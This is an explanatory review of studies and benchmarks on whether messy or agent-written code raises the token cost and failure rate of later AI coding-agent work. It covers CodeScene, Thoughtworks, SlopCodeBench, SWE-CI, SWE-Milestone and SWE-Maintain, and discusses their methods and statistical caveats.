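Trivedi and Schmitt then wrote 33 tasks. They used agents to draft them, and selected and edited the outlines by hand. Each task describes the behaviour wanted without naming any files or functions, so the agent has to find the code to change. Thirteen tasks involve a dense, complicated part of one class or function, and 14 require changes in two or more modules. The other six are controls in parts of the code that are the same in both versions. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted every task ten times on each version, for a total of 660 runs.

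The agent did about equally well on both, passing 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. But on the cleaner code it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. On the cleaner code, the agent also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

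The saving varied widely between tasks. On the cleaner code, the agent used 10.7% fewer input tokens for tasks that spanned several modules, but 1.8% more for tasks in one complicated place. Two examples suggest why. In commons-bcel, a library for working with compiled Java programs, the cleanup replaced two functions several hundred lines long with short ones that call about ten named helpers. The agent could then search for the right helper, and it used 35% fewer input tokens even though the files were no smaller. In genie, the cleanup added helpers around a complicated piece of logic but left the logic unchanged. The agent had more code to look through and used 8% more tokens.

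The token saving is also uncertain. Outside the control tasks, the agent used fewer tokens on the cleaner version in 16 tasks and more in 11. If cleanliness made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 44% of the time. On the control tasks, where the relevant code was identical in both versions, the agent used 3.8% more input tokens on the cleaner version, so a difference of a few percent can easily be noise.

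Comments also affect token use. In one pair, the clean side took 1.2% more input tokens, but 18.0% fewer after Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments. The drop in repeat visits to edited files is more consistent. It appeared in all six pairs, although it ranged from 7% to 69%.

This design comes close to isolating code debt. Both versions pass the projects' tests, so a difference in later cost is unlikely to come from an existing error in one version. But the tasks left little room for messy code to cause failures, because the agent passed more than 90% of the tests anyway. The researchers also ran only their own hidden tests, so they could not detect regressions that messy code may have caused in other parts of the program.

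### Splitting a 17,155-line file

Seven percent is a modest saving, but the messiest real code may be much worse than any in these pairs. *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026), an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes an application of about 150,000 lines that agents had written almost entirely without human review. One file, which handled all database access, had grown to 17,155 lines. Almost every query repeated the same code for sending a request and converting the data.

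The developer had an agent refactor the file (restructure it without changing its behaviour) in small steps. After each step, a fresh agent made the same trial change, adding functions that let a user watch an item, stop watching it and list the items watched. The developer recorded the cost of the change and discarded it before the next step.

| Stage of the refactoring | Lines in the database code | Lines in its largest file | Input tokens for the trial change |
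|---|---|---|---|
| Before refactoring | 17,155 | 17,155 | 159,564 |
| Repeated code extracted into shared functions | 16,469 | 16,469 | 171,251 |
| Queries and interface definitions moved to other files | 16,508 | 13,845 | 132,558 |
| Main database code partly split up | 16,550 | 9,269 | 104,080 |
| Main database code fully split up | 16,608 | 3,695 | 27,360 |

Removing repetition came first and did not measurably reduce token use. Token use began to fall when the agent moved code into separate files, and the last split alone accounts for about 60% of the total saving. The amount of database code hardly changed, so the trial agent saved tokens by opening less of it. According to the article, cutting a file at random would probably not help as much, because an agent would have to search many pieces for the relevant code. The earlier steps may also have made a sensible split easier. Nobody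 tested either possibility by splitting the original file straight away.

The refactoring used at most 5 million tokens and saved 132,204 on each later change of this kind, so the savings would exceed the tokens used after about 38 changes (5,000,000 ÷ 132,204 = 37.8). The number may be lower, because the 5 million includes designing the experiment, writing the refactoring plan twice and various unrelated tasks. At the article's price of $3 per million input tokens, each change saves about 40 cents. Even a few minutes of a developer's time would cost more than that, and the agent needed human guidance to plan the refactoring and to carry out the most valuable step, which it had skipped.

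The token counts are estimates too. Each trial agent reported how many characters it had read, and the developer divided by four. The starting figure is about 37 characters per line of the file, roughly enough to read the whole file once. An agent that searched the file and opened only the relevant part would have gained less from the split. Actual bills also depend on how often the system resends the same text to the model.

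The experiment covered one application and one simple change, with one run per step. Input tokens rose and fell by several thousand between early steps that should have made little difference, but that variation is much too small to explain a fall of 83%. The agent wrote slightly more output at the end than at the start, and the change took 454 seconds instead of 342, although a slow network and an oversized build cache may have affected the times. The article does not compare how well the trial changes worked. Thoughtworks sells software development and related advice, so it benefits if clients see refactoring as a good investment.

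### CodeScene's studies of healthy and unhealthy code

CodeScene has the most direct commercial interest of the three companies, because the studies test CodeHealth, the score it sells. One of these studies, by Borg and colleagues, examines failures as well as cost. They asked models to refactor 5,000 Python programs from programming competitions, half of them healthy by the CodeHealth score and half not, and then ran each program's tests to see whether the model had broken it.

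All five mid-sized models broke healthy programs less often than less healthy ones. The best, Qwen3-Coder-30B, broke 19% of the healthy programs and 28% of the others. Gemma 3 broke 44% and 59%. File length is unlikely to explain the difference, because every program had between 60 and 120 lines. But the less healthy programs may solve harder problems, which would make them easier to break however well written they were. CodeHealth was a weak predictor for individual programs. Simple models based on CodeHealth, the number of lines and a measure of the language model's uncertainty separated broken results from working ones only slightly better than chance.

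For stronger systems, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% of healthy programs and 16% of the others, while Claude Code broke 4% and 5%. Those tests used only 1,000 programs, so they could have missed a real difference of several percentage points. Claude Code also made cautious changes, mostly to names and formatting.

In a second study, *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation*, Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-Coder write tests for about 24,600 competition programs in Python, Java and C++. They judged the tests partly by mutation score, the share of small, deliberately inserted bugs that the tests caught. Healthier code tended to get better tests. The correlations were 0.21 for Java and 0.34 for C++, and they hardly changed after the researchers controlled for lines of code. For Python, which had only 251 programs, the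 correlation was 0.18 and was no longer significant after the same adjustment.

The study also found that the least healthy Java and C++ files took about 45% and 44% more input tokens than the healthiest. The model received each file once, in a single prompt, so these figures measure how much text the files contain, not extra work by an agent dealing with bad code. Among files with the same number of lines, unhealthy Java and C++ files still had more tokens, but the link essentially disappeared for Python.

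CodeScene's marketing is less careful. *Unhealthy code is burning your token usage* uses these figures to claim that agents consume "up to 50% more tokens" on unhealthy code. It says the finding holds after controlling for size but omits the exception for Python, and it recommends a CodeScene product as the remedy.

A third study, *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026), did use agents, on real projects. The researchers took 465 pull requests that agents had written for 246 open-source projects. Four agents reviewed each pull request, and a fifth agent made the fixes they asked for. The researchers ran this process with each of three models. One of the four researchers works for CodeScene. The team publicly registered its hypotheses before analysing the results, which makes it harder to pick out favourable findings afterwards.

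For pull requests of the same size, agents used 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens for each extra point of CodeHealth, depending on the model. Most of the difference came while they were reading and reviewing. On less healthy code, they took more turns and read more text but made about the same number of comments.

When the researchers then added file length to the analysis, the link with CodeHealth was no longer distinguishable from zero for any of the models. The typical file in the least healthy group had 2,146 lines, compared with 128 in the healthiest. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues argue that poor structure raises the cost by making files longer, since a file often becomes long because nobody divided it into sensible parts. This is plausible and consistent with the Thoughtworks experiment. But some files are long for other reasons, such as being generated by a program, and the study cannot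 distinguish these from poorly divided files. On this evidence, a team could predict review costs about as well by counting lines as by buying a CodeHealth score.

The researchers had also predicted that three code smells would raise the cost of making fixes. Complex functions and complicated conditions were weakly correlated with higher cost for all three models, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.21. Duplication was not correlated with higher cost for any of them.

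### Reading, breaking and missing things

Of the kinds of later effort, static metrics have best tracked how much text an agent has to read. Much of this is due to file length, which is easy to measure. In the commons-bcel example, however, the agent read less once it could search for functions by name, even though the files stayed the same size.

The metrics are much less reliable as predictors of whether a change will succeed. CodeHealth was associated with how often mid-sized models broke short programs, but the association was weak or absent with Claude. Rule violations made no difference to Claude Code's pass rate. For the Maintainability Index, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ramirez and Ekler in which the correlation with fixing real issues was 0.10 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran in one agent system and 0.44 in another. Because its predictive value changes that much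 with the software around the model, the index is a weak basis for comparing code.

Evidence about human maintainers is older and comes mainly from CodeScene. Tornhill and Borg (2022) analyzed 39 commercial codebases and found that developers took considerably longer to work on files with low CodeHealth and that those files contained more defects. The study was observational, so the low-scoring files may simply have been the ones that implemented the hardest functionality.

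The results for duplication are the easiest to misread. Removing duplication saved no tokens in the Thoughtworks experiment, and duplication did not predict the cost of fixes in the review study. But the main danger in the tax example was a missed copy, and token counts would not show that mistake. An agent that missed a copy might even use fewer tokens, because it made one fewer edit.

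## Benchmarks in which agents keep extending their own code

Reviews and metrics predict how hard code will be to change, but changing it is a more direct test. An early benchmark of this kind, MaintainBench, used short programs. In *MaintainCoder*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) turned 170 programming exercises, from beginners' tasks to competition problems, into more than 500 changed versions. Some changes add a feature that builds on the original program. Others alter its inputs or outputs, require a different data structure, or make it handle errors such as division by zero.

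In the test, a model or system first writes a program for the original exercise, and then a fixed model, such as GPT-4o-mini, adapts that program to the changed version. Since the same model makes all the changes, differences in the results should come from the starting programs. The test measures how often at least one of five attempts passes the new tests, how many lines change, and how similar the program's structure is before and after the changes.

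MaintainCoder divides programming among several agents. Some analyse the requirements and plan the structure, one writes the code, and another runs and repairs it. When GPT-4o-mini wrote programs this way, later changes succeeded 50.5% of the time on a set of mid-level problems, compared with 35.5% for programs it wrote directly. With DeepSeek-V3, the rate rose from 59.5% to 62.5% on the same problems and from 21.9% to 36.7% on one set of competition problems.

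The effort figures are less convincing. On the mid-level problems, the changed lines fell from 140% to 29.4% of the original program's length because MaintainCoder's programs were much longer to begin with. The number of changed lines rose from 17 to 19. Wang and colleagues prefer the percentage because good restructuring often adds lines, but padding a program with extra lines would also lower it.

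Much of the higher success rate may also come from debugging rather than better design. Without the agent that runs and repairs the code, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on the mid-level problems dropped from 50.5% to 40.0%. In three of six combinations of model and problem set, the success rate without this agent was lower than the rate for programs the model had written directly. GPT-4o-mini solved only 44% of the original mid-level problems even with five attempts, so many of the changes must have started from a program that was already wrong.

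MaintainBench also makes only one change to each program. Wang and colleagues define maintainability as the total effort over a long series of changes, but they stop after the first to limit the cost. Several benchmarks from 2026 run a full series of changes and have the agent make each one on top of its own earlier work.

### SlopCodeBench's code-search problem

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 hand-written programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent starts with an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the code how the program is organised.

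The specifications cover only behaviour visible from outside, such as the commands a program accepts and the output it prints. The agent decides what functions and files to create, and it never sees the tests or its test results. It keeps its own code between checkpoints, so a bad early decision can cause problems later. Some earlier benchmarks prevent this by replacing the agent's code with a reference solution at each checkpoint.

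One problem is to write a tool that searches source code:

- Checkpoint 1: find exact text, or text that fits a character pattern, in Python files.
- Checkpoint 2: search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
- Checkpoint 3: search by the structure of the code, with placeholders for parts that can vary.
- Checkpoint 4: support more selective rules and automatic fixes.
- Checkpoint 5: add Go, Rust and Java.

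The quickest solution to the first checkpoint is a single function that opens every file ending in `.py` and searches its text. For the second, the agent can add a few branches for the new file types. This approach fails at the third checkpoint, where a pattern such as `print($X)` should match a `print` call whatever is between the brackets, including another call with its own brackets. Plain text matching can't reliably find where such an expression ends, so the tool needs a parser for each language to work out the structure of the code. If checks for the language are spread through the search function, the agent has to rework all of them now and again when three more languages are added, whereas a program that already keeps everything about a language in one place mostly just needs new code for each language.

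In one agent's solution, the function that finds matches had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with branches for every kind of rule inside a single loop. The first specification mentions only Python, so the agent could not have known at the start that five more languages would follow, and preparing for them could have been wasted effort. But the agent could have reorganised the code at the second or third checkpoint, when the direction was clear.

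### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues use two metrics to follow the structure of the code from one checkpoint to the next. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Each function gets a mass, which is its cyclomatic complexity (the number of decision points plus one) times the square root of its number of lines:

mass = complexity × √lines

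Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. For a program with three functions, the calculation looks like this:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| B | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| C | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

Only function A has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 200 ÷ 240, or 83%. The cut-off matters a lot in a program this small. If someone split A into three functions with complexities of 8, 7 and 7, all 19 of A's decision points would remain, but erosion would fall to zero.

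Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The patterns include variables used only once and empty-list checks before loops that would do nothing on an empty list anyway. A line that fits several patterns counts once.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. For example, in a run by Claude Opus 4.7 on a problem called forge, the `main()` function first used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had replaced it with a hand-written loop in which each of seven options had two nearly identical branches, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. The function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its complexity from 13 to 92. An eighth option would need two more branches, although a single helper function could have handled all the options.

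### Few checkpoints passed in full

A checkpoint counts as solved under the strict score only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated score ignores the earlier tests, and the core score covers only behaviour that the current specification states or shows in an example.

None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT 5.5 had the best strict score, 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints), and the best isolated score, 28.1% (55 checkpoints). Claude Opus 4.6 had the best core score, 67.3%. So agents usually got the main behaviour right but missed less obvious cases. At the 26 checkpoints counted in GPT 5.5's isolated score but not its strict score, the program passed all the tests for new features and failed only tests for older ones, because an earlier error was still there or the agent had just broken something.

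Newer models have improved little on the strict score. Among the top four runs on a later leaderboard, on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page, GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict score at 16.3%, or 32 checkpoints. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both reach 14.3%, although Opus 5.5 raises the core score to 74.0%. GPT-6 Astra's erosion is 0.56 and its verbosity is 0.16, compared with 0.49 and 0.32 for GPT 5.5 in the original study. If the leaderboard calculates verbosity the same way, the newer model writes much less redundant code but passes only about three more checkpoints.

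### Agents' code and 473 human repositories

Programs usually get messier as they grow, whoever writes them. To find out whether agents' code was unusually bad, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same metrics to 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each repository's history, 13,667 in total.

The latest versions of these projects had an average erosion of 0.34 and verbosity of 0.19. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 and 0.44, or 2.0 and 2.3 times as much. Hobby projects scored about the same as those with more than 10,000 stars on GitHub. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects with enough data and 77% of the agents' runs, while verbosity rose in 68% of those projects and 75.5% of the runs.

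Comparing levels is more informative for erosion than for verbosity, because the researchers based some of their 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, and human developers may have wasteful habits that the list doesn't cover. The speed of decline is harder still to compare. Agents' erosion rose by 0.026 per checkpoint and the typical human project's by 0.005 per sampled commit, but a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a commit may change a few lines of a large old one. Many unsampled commits also fall between the sampled ones. The sample includes only human projects that somebody kept maintaining, so it leaves out many that became too messy to continue.

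### Cleaner code did not pass more checkpoints

High erosion is only a problem if it makes later work harder, and SlopCodeBench provides little evidence that it does. Erosion at one checkpoint had a correlation of −0.02 with the pass rate at the next and 0.17 with its cost. The number of lines of code had stronger correlations, −0.21 with the pass rate and 0.50 with cost. Programs are longest at the later checkpoints, so harder tasks there may explain part of the difference. Neither duplication nor the wasteful patterns predicted the pass rate much better than erosion did.

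An experiment with prompts is more informative because it deliberately changed the quality of the code. The basic prompt contained only an instruction to implement the specification completely. A quality prompt added instructions to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and other bad habits.

| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints passed (strict) | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
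|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Quality | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.4 | Quality | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | Quality | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |

The quality prompt reduced erosion by between a third and more than a half. With GPT 5.5, erosion fell well below the average for human projects. The code started out better, but it generally still got worse from one checkpoint to the next at about the same pace as without the prompt. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over the run. A third prompt, which made the agent plan before writing, reduced erosion less and lowered the strict score by 3.6 percentage points on average.

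GPT 5.5's drop from 14.8% to 9.2% is a difference of 11 checkpoints, and a single early error can make several of them fail, so the drop doesn't show that clean code causes failures. Long instructions about style may also have distracted the agent from unusual cases. Still, if poor structure had been the main reason for later failures, cutting erosion by more than half should have raised the score, and it did not. Few checkpoints were passed in full, so most runs probably contained an early error that better structure would not have removed. Three to eight checkpoints may also be too few for structural problems to become serious.

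### SWE-CI and the weight of later rounds

In SlopCodeBench, agents write new, fairly small programs. In SWE-CI, Chen and colleagues instead give agents an existing project and have them move it towards a version that its developers reached months later. The benchmark's 100 tasks come from 68 Python repositories.

Two agents, normally running the same model, work in a loop based on continuous integration for up to 20 rounds. In each round, an outside system runs the target version's tests on the current code. The agents can read the tests but may not run them. The Architect reads the failures, finds their causes and writes up to five requirements, starting with those that should fix the most tests. The Programmer then edits the code to meet them.

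Chen and colleagues score the code after each round by a measure they call normalised change. Let n be the number of tests that pass now, n₀ the number that passed at the start, and n* the number that pass on the target version. Then:

a = (n − n₀) ÷ (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀

a = (n − n₀) ÷ n₀ if n is below n₀

Suppose 100 tests pass at the start and 150 pass on the target version. If 130 pass after a round, the score is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. If only 80 pass, the score is −20 ÷ 100 = −0.2. A score of 1 means the agents' code passes as many tests as the target version, and −1 means the agents have broken everything that used to work.

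EvoScore combines the rounds into a weighted average, with a weight of γ to the power i for round i. If γ is 1, all rounds count equally. If it is higher, later rounds count more. With γ = 1.5, the weights for three rounds are 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375, which is enough to reverse the ranking of these two hypothetical agents:

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 1.5 |
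|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Steady progress | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The extra weight is supposed to reward agents whose early decisions make later changes easier. Raising γ moved Kimi, GLM and Qwen models up the ranking and MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek models down. Claude models stayed near the top throughout. Chen and colleagues suggest that the providers' training methods explain the differences, but they did not test this.

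The set of tests is fixed, so the fast starter's score can only drop from 0.6 to 0.2 if tests that used to pass now fail. A score that levels off is harder to interpret. The code may have become difficult to change, but the Architect also picks the most productive fixes first, which leaves the hardest ones for the end. All the providers' models made their steepest gains in roughly the first four rounds. A poor Architect can also hold back a good Programmer.

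The regression results don't depend on a choice of weights. Most of the 20 models avoided breaking any previously passing test in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. It is much less clear whether regressions became more common over successive rounds. Their frequency rose for 12 of the 20 models, which is close to what chance would produce.

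### Milestones, releases and conflicting requests

Four other benchmarks each add something that SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI lack. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups the commits of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development, and records which ones depend on others. In the continuous version, an agent works through a project's milestones, building on its own code from one to the next. In the independent version, it starts each of the same milestones from the developers' code.

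Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the continuous version, 38.0%, while scores in the independent version exceeded 80%. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% independently and 21.1% continuously. Both versions used the same milestones, so the difference must come from the agent working on its own earlier code or from the long session itself.

But the size of the gap depends heavily on the scoring. Each milestone's score combines recall (the share of its new tests that pass) with precision (which falls when old tests break). A milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones on average. If an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 100 old ones, perhaps through a single faulty import, its precision is about 15% and its score is 26%. A mistake that isn't fixed can also keep tests failing at later milestones.

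When Deng and colleagues followed individual tests through the runs of Claude Opus 4.6, failures carried over from earlier milestones made up a growing share of all failures. Recall rose steadily, so the agent could still add features, but precision levelled off because the agent did not repair what it had broken. They describe the result as accumulating technical debt, but much of what they measured is earlier failures that were never fixed.

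*SWE-Chain* (2026) uses official releases as its steps because maintainers deliver changes to users that way. It has 12 chains from nine Python packages, with 155 upgrades in total. Its precision score counts only tests that passed on the agent's previous version, so an old mistake does not lower the score again at every step. If an upgrade leaves the code unable to run the tests properly, the agent gets one chance to fix the problem. This repair raised average precision from 54.0% to 65.4%, which suggests that many regressions were easy to fix once identified. The share of required new behaviour that worked rose less, from 39.7% to 44.8%.

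The researchers also varied how they described the upgrades in one chain, from the testing tool pytest. When they stated only the problem for each upgrade, Claude Opus 4.7 achieved 62.6% of the new behaviour with a precision of 7.8%. When they added the expected behaviour and the constraints, it achieved 66.1% with a precision of 88.1%. GPT-5.5's precision rose from 9.5% to 92.1%. This is one chain, but it shows that an agent can cause many regressions because a request leaves out what must stay the same, even when the starting code is sound.

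The steps in a chain may also be only loosely related. *FeatureArc* (2026) points out that some benchmarks link pull requests that need not belong to the same feature. A badly organised function does no harm to a later task that never touches it, so *FeatureArc* follows a single feature through a project's history, with each stage extending the one before.

New requirements can also contradict earlier ones. Each of the 26 tasks in *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes at least one correction and one conflict, and the tasks have 227 rounds in total. The tests cover only the requirements that still apply. Unlike the other benchmarks, this one stops as soon as the agent fails a round and counts all the remaining rounds as failures. Every round the agent attempts therefore starts with code that has passed all the tests so far, so the agent can't inherit a failure that those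 tests can detect.

Shen and colleagues compare this score, based on the best of four attempts, with how often an agent solves a round in a single attempt when all the earlier work comes from a reference solution. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54.0% on its own code and 76.7% on the reference code. For most agents the gap was between 22 and 40 points. The ranking also differed, with Claude Opus 4.6 first on reference code, at 78.9%, but third on its own, at 44.0%.

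The scoring rules alone could produce a gap as large as Opus 4.7's, so these gaps don't measure how much worse the agents' code was as a starting point. Suppose an agent has a 77% chance of passing any round, whoever wrote the earlier code. In a nine-round task, which is about the average length, stopping at the first failure would reduce its expected score to about 34%. Taking the best of four attempts would leave the score there if the attempts always failed at the same round, and raise it to as much as 70% if they failed independently. Opus 4.7's score of 54.0% is within that range.

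The small number of chains is another reason for caution. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) puts the margin of error at about 25 percentage points for SWE-Chain and 30 for SWE-Milestone. Those margins count each chain as a single result, so they may be too wide for scores that average over thousands of tests. But steps in the same chain are far from independent, so counting every test as a separate result would make the margins too narrow.

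### Three explanations for the same failure

If an agent passes the first two checkpoints of the code-search problem and fails the third, the failure could have any of three causes, and the result is the same in each case. The third task may be harder, because searching by structure requires a parser and searching text does not, so the agent might have failed even with an excellent program to start from. The program may work but be badly organised, with language checks in a dozen places, one of which the agent forgot to update. Or the program may already have been wrong. For example, it may count columns in bytes instead of characters, which gives the wrong position after an accented letter, and the earlier tests would have missed this if they contained no accented letters.

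Averages over many runs have the same weakness. In SlopCodeBench, the core score fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Some decline would be likely even if every program were well built and correct, because the later specifications require different features and the agent has more existing code to read and preserve.

Receiving the requirements in pieces might also affect an agent's performance. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tests this by giving 12 models either the complete requirements at the start or a series of requests, with or without corrective feedback. But if an agent does worse with a series of requests, the cause may still be poor code structure or its own unnoticed errors.

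Running the same task from the developers' code, as SWE-Milestone does, removes the difference in difficulty. It doesn't separate the other two explanations, because an agent's code can differ from the developers' in both structure and correctness. To separate them, an evaluator has to give agents the same request on the developers' code, on agent code that has passed every check, and on agent code with a known mistake. Cuadron and Gupta do this in BOBA-Bench.

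## Follow-on tasks run on human-written and agent-written code

In a paired experiment, an agent attempts the same later task twice, starting once from human-written code and once from agent-written code. The agent, instructions and hidden tests stay the same, so any consistent difference in success comes from the starting code.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 later tasks, each once from human-written code and once from agent-written code. It completes 50 from either starting point, 12 only from the human code and 6 only from the agent code, and it fails the other 32 both times. Its success rate is 62% on human code and 56% on agent code, a difference of 6 points. Only the 18 tasks with mixed results affect that difference. Some of those results are due to chance, because an agent rarely writes the same solution twice, so a study needs many pairs before a few extra failures on one side are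 strong evidence of a real difference.

Even a reliable difference in follow-on results doesn't show whether the agent-written code was hard to change or already wrong. Three studies from 2026 investigated which was true, and their main results seem to conflict.

### CodeThread: emptying functions and filling them again

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* uses a method called CodeThread to turn an ordinary benchmark task into two steps. The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and FeatBench, a set of feature requests, and deleted the bodies of the functions involved in each task, leaving only the functions' names and inputs. An agent first wrote new bodies from a description, then did the original benchmark task on top of its own code. For comparison, the same agent did the benchmark task on the project's human-written code.

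One of the emptied functions, `_cstack` in the astronomy library astropy, joins two matrices side by side. Its description covers the inputs, the result, the error to raise if the sizes do not match, and the steps to follow. Given those steps, the agent probably writes code closer to the original than it would if it designed the function itself, so the comparison may miss some differences in structure.

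The researchers kept a rewritten version only if it passed all the tests of existing behaviour and failed all the tests for the later benchmark task. They required the failures because if an agent had already solved that task, there would be nothing to compare. They treated versions that met both conditions as functionally equivalent to the human code.

The study started with 1,377 tasks from 78 projects in ten programming languages. Its main comparison covers far fewer, because it uses only the 406 tasks for which all four models produced an acceptable first step. Pooling the four benchmarks gives these results:

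| Model | Success on human code | Success on its own code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | 47.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 46.1% | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 52.2% | 42.6% | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53.4% | 47.3% | −6.2 |
| All four | 51.2% | 45.8% | −5.5 |

The largest drop on a single benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 4 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent did at least as well on its own code as on human-written code. The largest gain, 6.2 points for Claude on FeatBench, amounts to one task out of 16. Refactoring tasks had the largest average drop, 8.2 points, and bug fixes had the smallest, 4.1.

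Each model attempted each version once. Across all the tasks each model could use, including those outside the shared 406, the two runs had different outcomes in 454 pairs. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 64% of these and only on its own in 36%. That split is too uneven to be due to chance alone, but many of the differences were clearly due to chance.

### Changed checks and error handling

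The researchers then looked for what distinguished the pairs that favoured human code. Differences between the two starting versions in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, volume and number of lines did not predict which version would do better. The clearest sign in the starting code was a change in how a function checked its inputs or handled errors. If the agent had changed either, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92).

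Longer second changes to the agent's code were also associated with failure, although a long patch may be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. All the factors together explained only a small part of the variation. A language model labelled the changes in checks and error handling, and a person who reviewed 50 of its labels confirmed 48.

The examples reveal more than the regression. In a TypeScript project, the agent's first step gave a menu option a `disabled` property that the human version lacks, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. The agent later added another option in the same way, and all nine tests of the new feature failed because the dialog never appeared. In a Python project, the human function rejects a call with two lists, while the agent's version accepts it and builds a result. The second step changed a different function, but a test that expected the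 rejection failed.

In both projects, the agent's first step passed the tests of existing behaviour but did not behave like the human code. The study counts the later failures as a maintainability problem. However, a dialog that no longer opens is an error the tests did not cover, and the code around it could still be tidy.

Such errors explain only part of the gap. A language model examined 262 pairs in which the agent's first step behaved differently from the human version and only the human version led to success. The difference remained after the second step in 86% of these pairs, but it caused the failing test in only 54 of them, or 21%. In another 195, the failure was unrelated to the difference. Many of those 195 failures were probably due to chance, since in about 160 pairs only the agent's version led to success. Code debt may account for some of the rest.

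### SWE-Maintain: sorting the pairs by earlier tests

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Maintain to separate inherited failures from code debt. It has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode has three tasks in their historical order, and every task starts in a fresh session.

Before accepting an episode, the researchers replayed the developers' own changes and checked that the tests from earlier tasks kept passing, except where a later change deliberately redefined the behaviour. So if an earlier test fails during an agent's run, the agent's work must be the reason.

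Five agent systems, each run with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of runs for the second and third tasks. The first task was a check on luck, since both runs in a pair start it from identical code and their success rates should match. The rates differed by only 1.8 points, in favour of the runs that later built on the agent's code.

On the later tasks, agents did 5.6 points worse on their own code than on the developers' code (interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss appeared in all ten combinations of system and model, and grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. When the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, success fell 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%.

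Pan and colleagues then sorted the pairs by whether the agent's code already failed an earlier test when the later task began:

| Agent's code at the start of the later task | Pairs | Difference on the new task alone | Difference when earlier tests must pass too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
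| Passes them, and the new task is not already done | 619 | −1.1 | +2.7 |

The −21.9 is partly due to how the later task is scored, because an earlier failure that nobody repairs counts against that task too. Scoring only the new task is fairer, and the pairs with an earlier failure then account for about nine-tenths of the total loss.

In 28% of the earlier failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched inputs, which may only mean that the tests expected the developers' choice of name. But in 38%, the code ran and gave wrong answers, and the agent still did 4.4 points worse on the new task in those cases. So the harm does not come only from unfinished work or naming differences.

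When the agent's code passed every earlier test and had not already solved the new task, the disadvantage disappeared. The difference was +2.7 points (interval −0.5 to +6.1), and Pan and colleagues conclude that this rules out a disadvantage larger than half a point. That conclusion holds only for the measure that includes the earlier tests. On the new task alone, the interval is −3.8 to +1.6, so a disadvantage of almost four points is still possible.

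These 619 pairs are also a selected group, because they include only tasks that follow an agent's successes. Agents starting from the developers' code resolved 54% of these tasks, compared with 24% of the tasks in the group with earlier failures. The comparison within the group is fair, since both runs are on the same task, but it provides little evidence about the code agents write when the work is hard.

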